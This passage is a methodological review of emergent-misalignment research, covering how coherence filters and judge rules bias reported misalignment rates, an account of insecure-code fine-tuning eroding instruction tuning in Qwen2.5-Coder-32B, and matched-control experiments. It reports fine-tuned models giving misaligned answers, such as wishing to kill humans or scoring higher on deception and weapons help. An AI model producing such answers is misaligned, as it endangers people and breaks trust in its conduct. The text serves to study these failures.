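Discarding incoherent answers can bias the misalignment rate in either direction. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 918 of its 1,200 answers were coherent and 54 of those were misaligned, which gives the published rate of 5.9%. Had the 282 discarded answers been coherent, the rate would have been 4.5% if all of them were aligned and 28% if all were misaligned. Neither extreme is realistic, but the published rate holds for all 1,200 answers only if the discarded ones would have been misaligned at the same rate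 as the rest, and nobody can score them to check.

Ability tests count incoherent answers as wrong, while the coherence filter excludes them from the misalignment rate. When a model starts writing incoherently, its GSM8K score can fall while the filter removes its most misaligned answers, which would hide a real link between capability loss and misalignment. If the filter mostly removes aligned answers instead, the misalignment rate rises as the ability score falls, and the resulting link is a product of the filter.

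Domingues and colleagues checked for one form of this bias by recomputing the shifts using only questions that had scored answers from both the starting and the fine-tuned model. The new shifts correlated perfectly with the old ones, so a changing mix of questions did not cause the results. But each question has ten answers, and if seven become incoherent, the question stays in with only the other three. The check therefore can't detect selection among answers to the same question.

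The coherence score also depends on what the judge reads. In EMERGE's "Are you sure?" test, the judge marked some reasonable one-letter replies as incoherent until the researchers showed it the original question. Gupta and colleagues used a rubric that reserves a score of 100 for answers with no hallucinations but also has the judge ignore correctness. A false answer caused by lost knowledge might therefore fail the coherence filter in one study and pass it in another.

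### Misalignment as eroded alignment

Giordani argues that training on insecure code erodes what instruction tuning added, so the pretrained model's behaviour returns, rather than teaching the model new bad behaviour. This is a version of the third account if the erosion also removes abilities that came from instruction tuning, but Giordani did not test ability.

He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model and a model fine-tuned on insecure code. In one example, an assistant is asked for a wish and says it wants to kill humans who are dangerous to it. The instruction-tuned model gave this answer a much lower probability than the other two. After the words "I wish I could", it favoured tokens such as "help", while the other two spread their probability more widely, including over "control" and "erase".

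Giordani then subtracted the pretrained model's average internal activity on insecure code from the instruction-tuned model's at each layer, to find the direction in which instruction tuning had shifted it. The insecure-code model stayed close to the instruction-tuned model along this direction in early layers, but moved back towards the pretrained model from about layer 30.

To explain why code affects conversation, Giordani extracted the main directions of this change separately for insecure code and for toxic replies. The leading direction for toxic replies closely matched the second direction for insecure code. Damage to a shared direction would weaken good behavior in both code and conversation. For refusals of the same toxic requests, the matching direction pointed the opposite way, which he takes as further support. The reversal is weak evidence because the standard method for finding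 such directions leaves their sign arbitrary.

His own figures on whole datasets complicate the account. They give the log-probability of each text, averaged over 400 examples, and values closer to zero mean the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Text | Instruction-tuned model | Pretrained model | Insecure-code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA answers | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 |
| Ordinary helpful answers (Alpaca) | −123.9 | −95.3 | −81.9 |
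| Toxic replies | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the probability the model assigned to harmless text as well as to toxic replies, so the rise for toxic replies doesn't show a specific loss of safety. On eight of the nine datasets, the insecure-code model assigned the text a higher probability than the pretrained model did, but the spread of its next-token probabilities had moved only 25% to 44% of the way back to the pretrained level. A model that had simply reverted would match the pretrained model on both measures. Fine-tuning on any outside text might produce this pattern by weakening the model's preference for its own phrasing. Giordani could have tested this with a model fine-tuned on secure code, but did not include one.

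Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned and pretrained models question by question. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the scores of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the pretrained model's. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30, so the pretrained model's score accounts for about 9% of the variation between questions. Even this correlation may arise because some questions tend to elicit harmful answers from any model.

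Other evidence counts against erosion as the whole explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein first took the larger falls in better-aligned models as a sign of erosion, but that relation disappears when the secure-code control is subtracted. They also found misalignment in two pretrained models, on one seed each. These models had no instruction tuning to erode, though such models may learn some good conduct from ordinary text. In EMERGE, instruction following barely changed, so any erosion there must have been selective.

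### The criticism that forgetting is under-tested

Gupta and colleagues object that the usual experiment, narrow fine-tuning followed by a few open-ended questions, can't show whether a model has acquired a new disposition or forgotten general reasoning or earlier safety training. They separate claims about what a model does, what effects its behaviour has, and what causes that behaviour. A misalignment rate supports only the first kind of claim. A causal claim needs an intervention, such as removing a suspected mechanism, and tests of other explanations.

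They also question the rates themselves. The 3.7% to 12.9% range comes from four ways of scoring the model trained on aesthetic preferences.

| Judge | A score of exactly 30 counts as aligned | A score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 12.9% |

Changing the judge alone adds 3 to 4 points, and the rest of the range comes from the rule for borderline scores. On answers from a model trained on legal data, changing that rule alone moved the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%. Averaging over the judge's probabilities gave 32.7% under either rule.

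EMERGE uses this averaging, and its two judges rank all eight models in the same order. For Ministral, they give shifts of 0.55 and 0.58. Disagreement between judges is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the weak correlations with capability, although both judges could make the same mistakes.

Small features of the training data can mislead researchers as well. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. When lengths were equalised and the meaning preserved, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

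Matched controls are the best evidence against the idea that misalignment is just forgetting. If ordinary forgetting made models look misaligned, similar training on harmless answers should do the same. In EMERGE, such training produced almost no misalignment. The misaligning fine-tunes scored higher than their controls on all eight behaviours, by 0.54 for deception and 0.06 for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the same kind of pairing in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two very large Qwen models, and finds that alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code.

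The controls don't rule out selective erosion, in which training on harmful answers weakens good conduct but training on harmless ones doesn't. They also don't show the effect of lost ability by itself, since on average they lost none. Testing that effect requires a harmless fine-tune that substantially reduces ability. Zheng and colleagues' training on correct mathematics, which lowered a Mistral model's general ability by 14.6 points, would be a good candidate. If such a model still behaved well on EMERGE's questions, lost ability would be an unlikely cause of the misalignment. If the judges marked many of its answers as misaligned, researchers would need to re-examine some of the published shifts.
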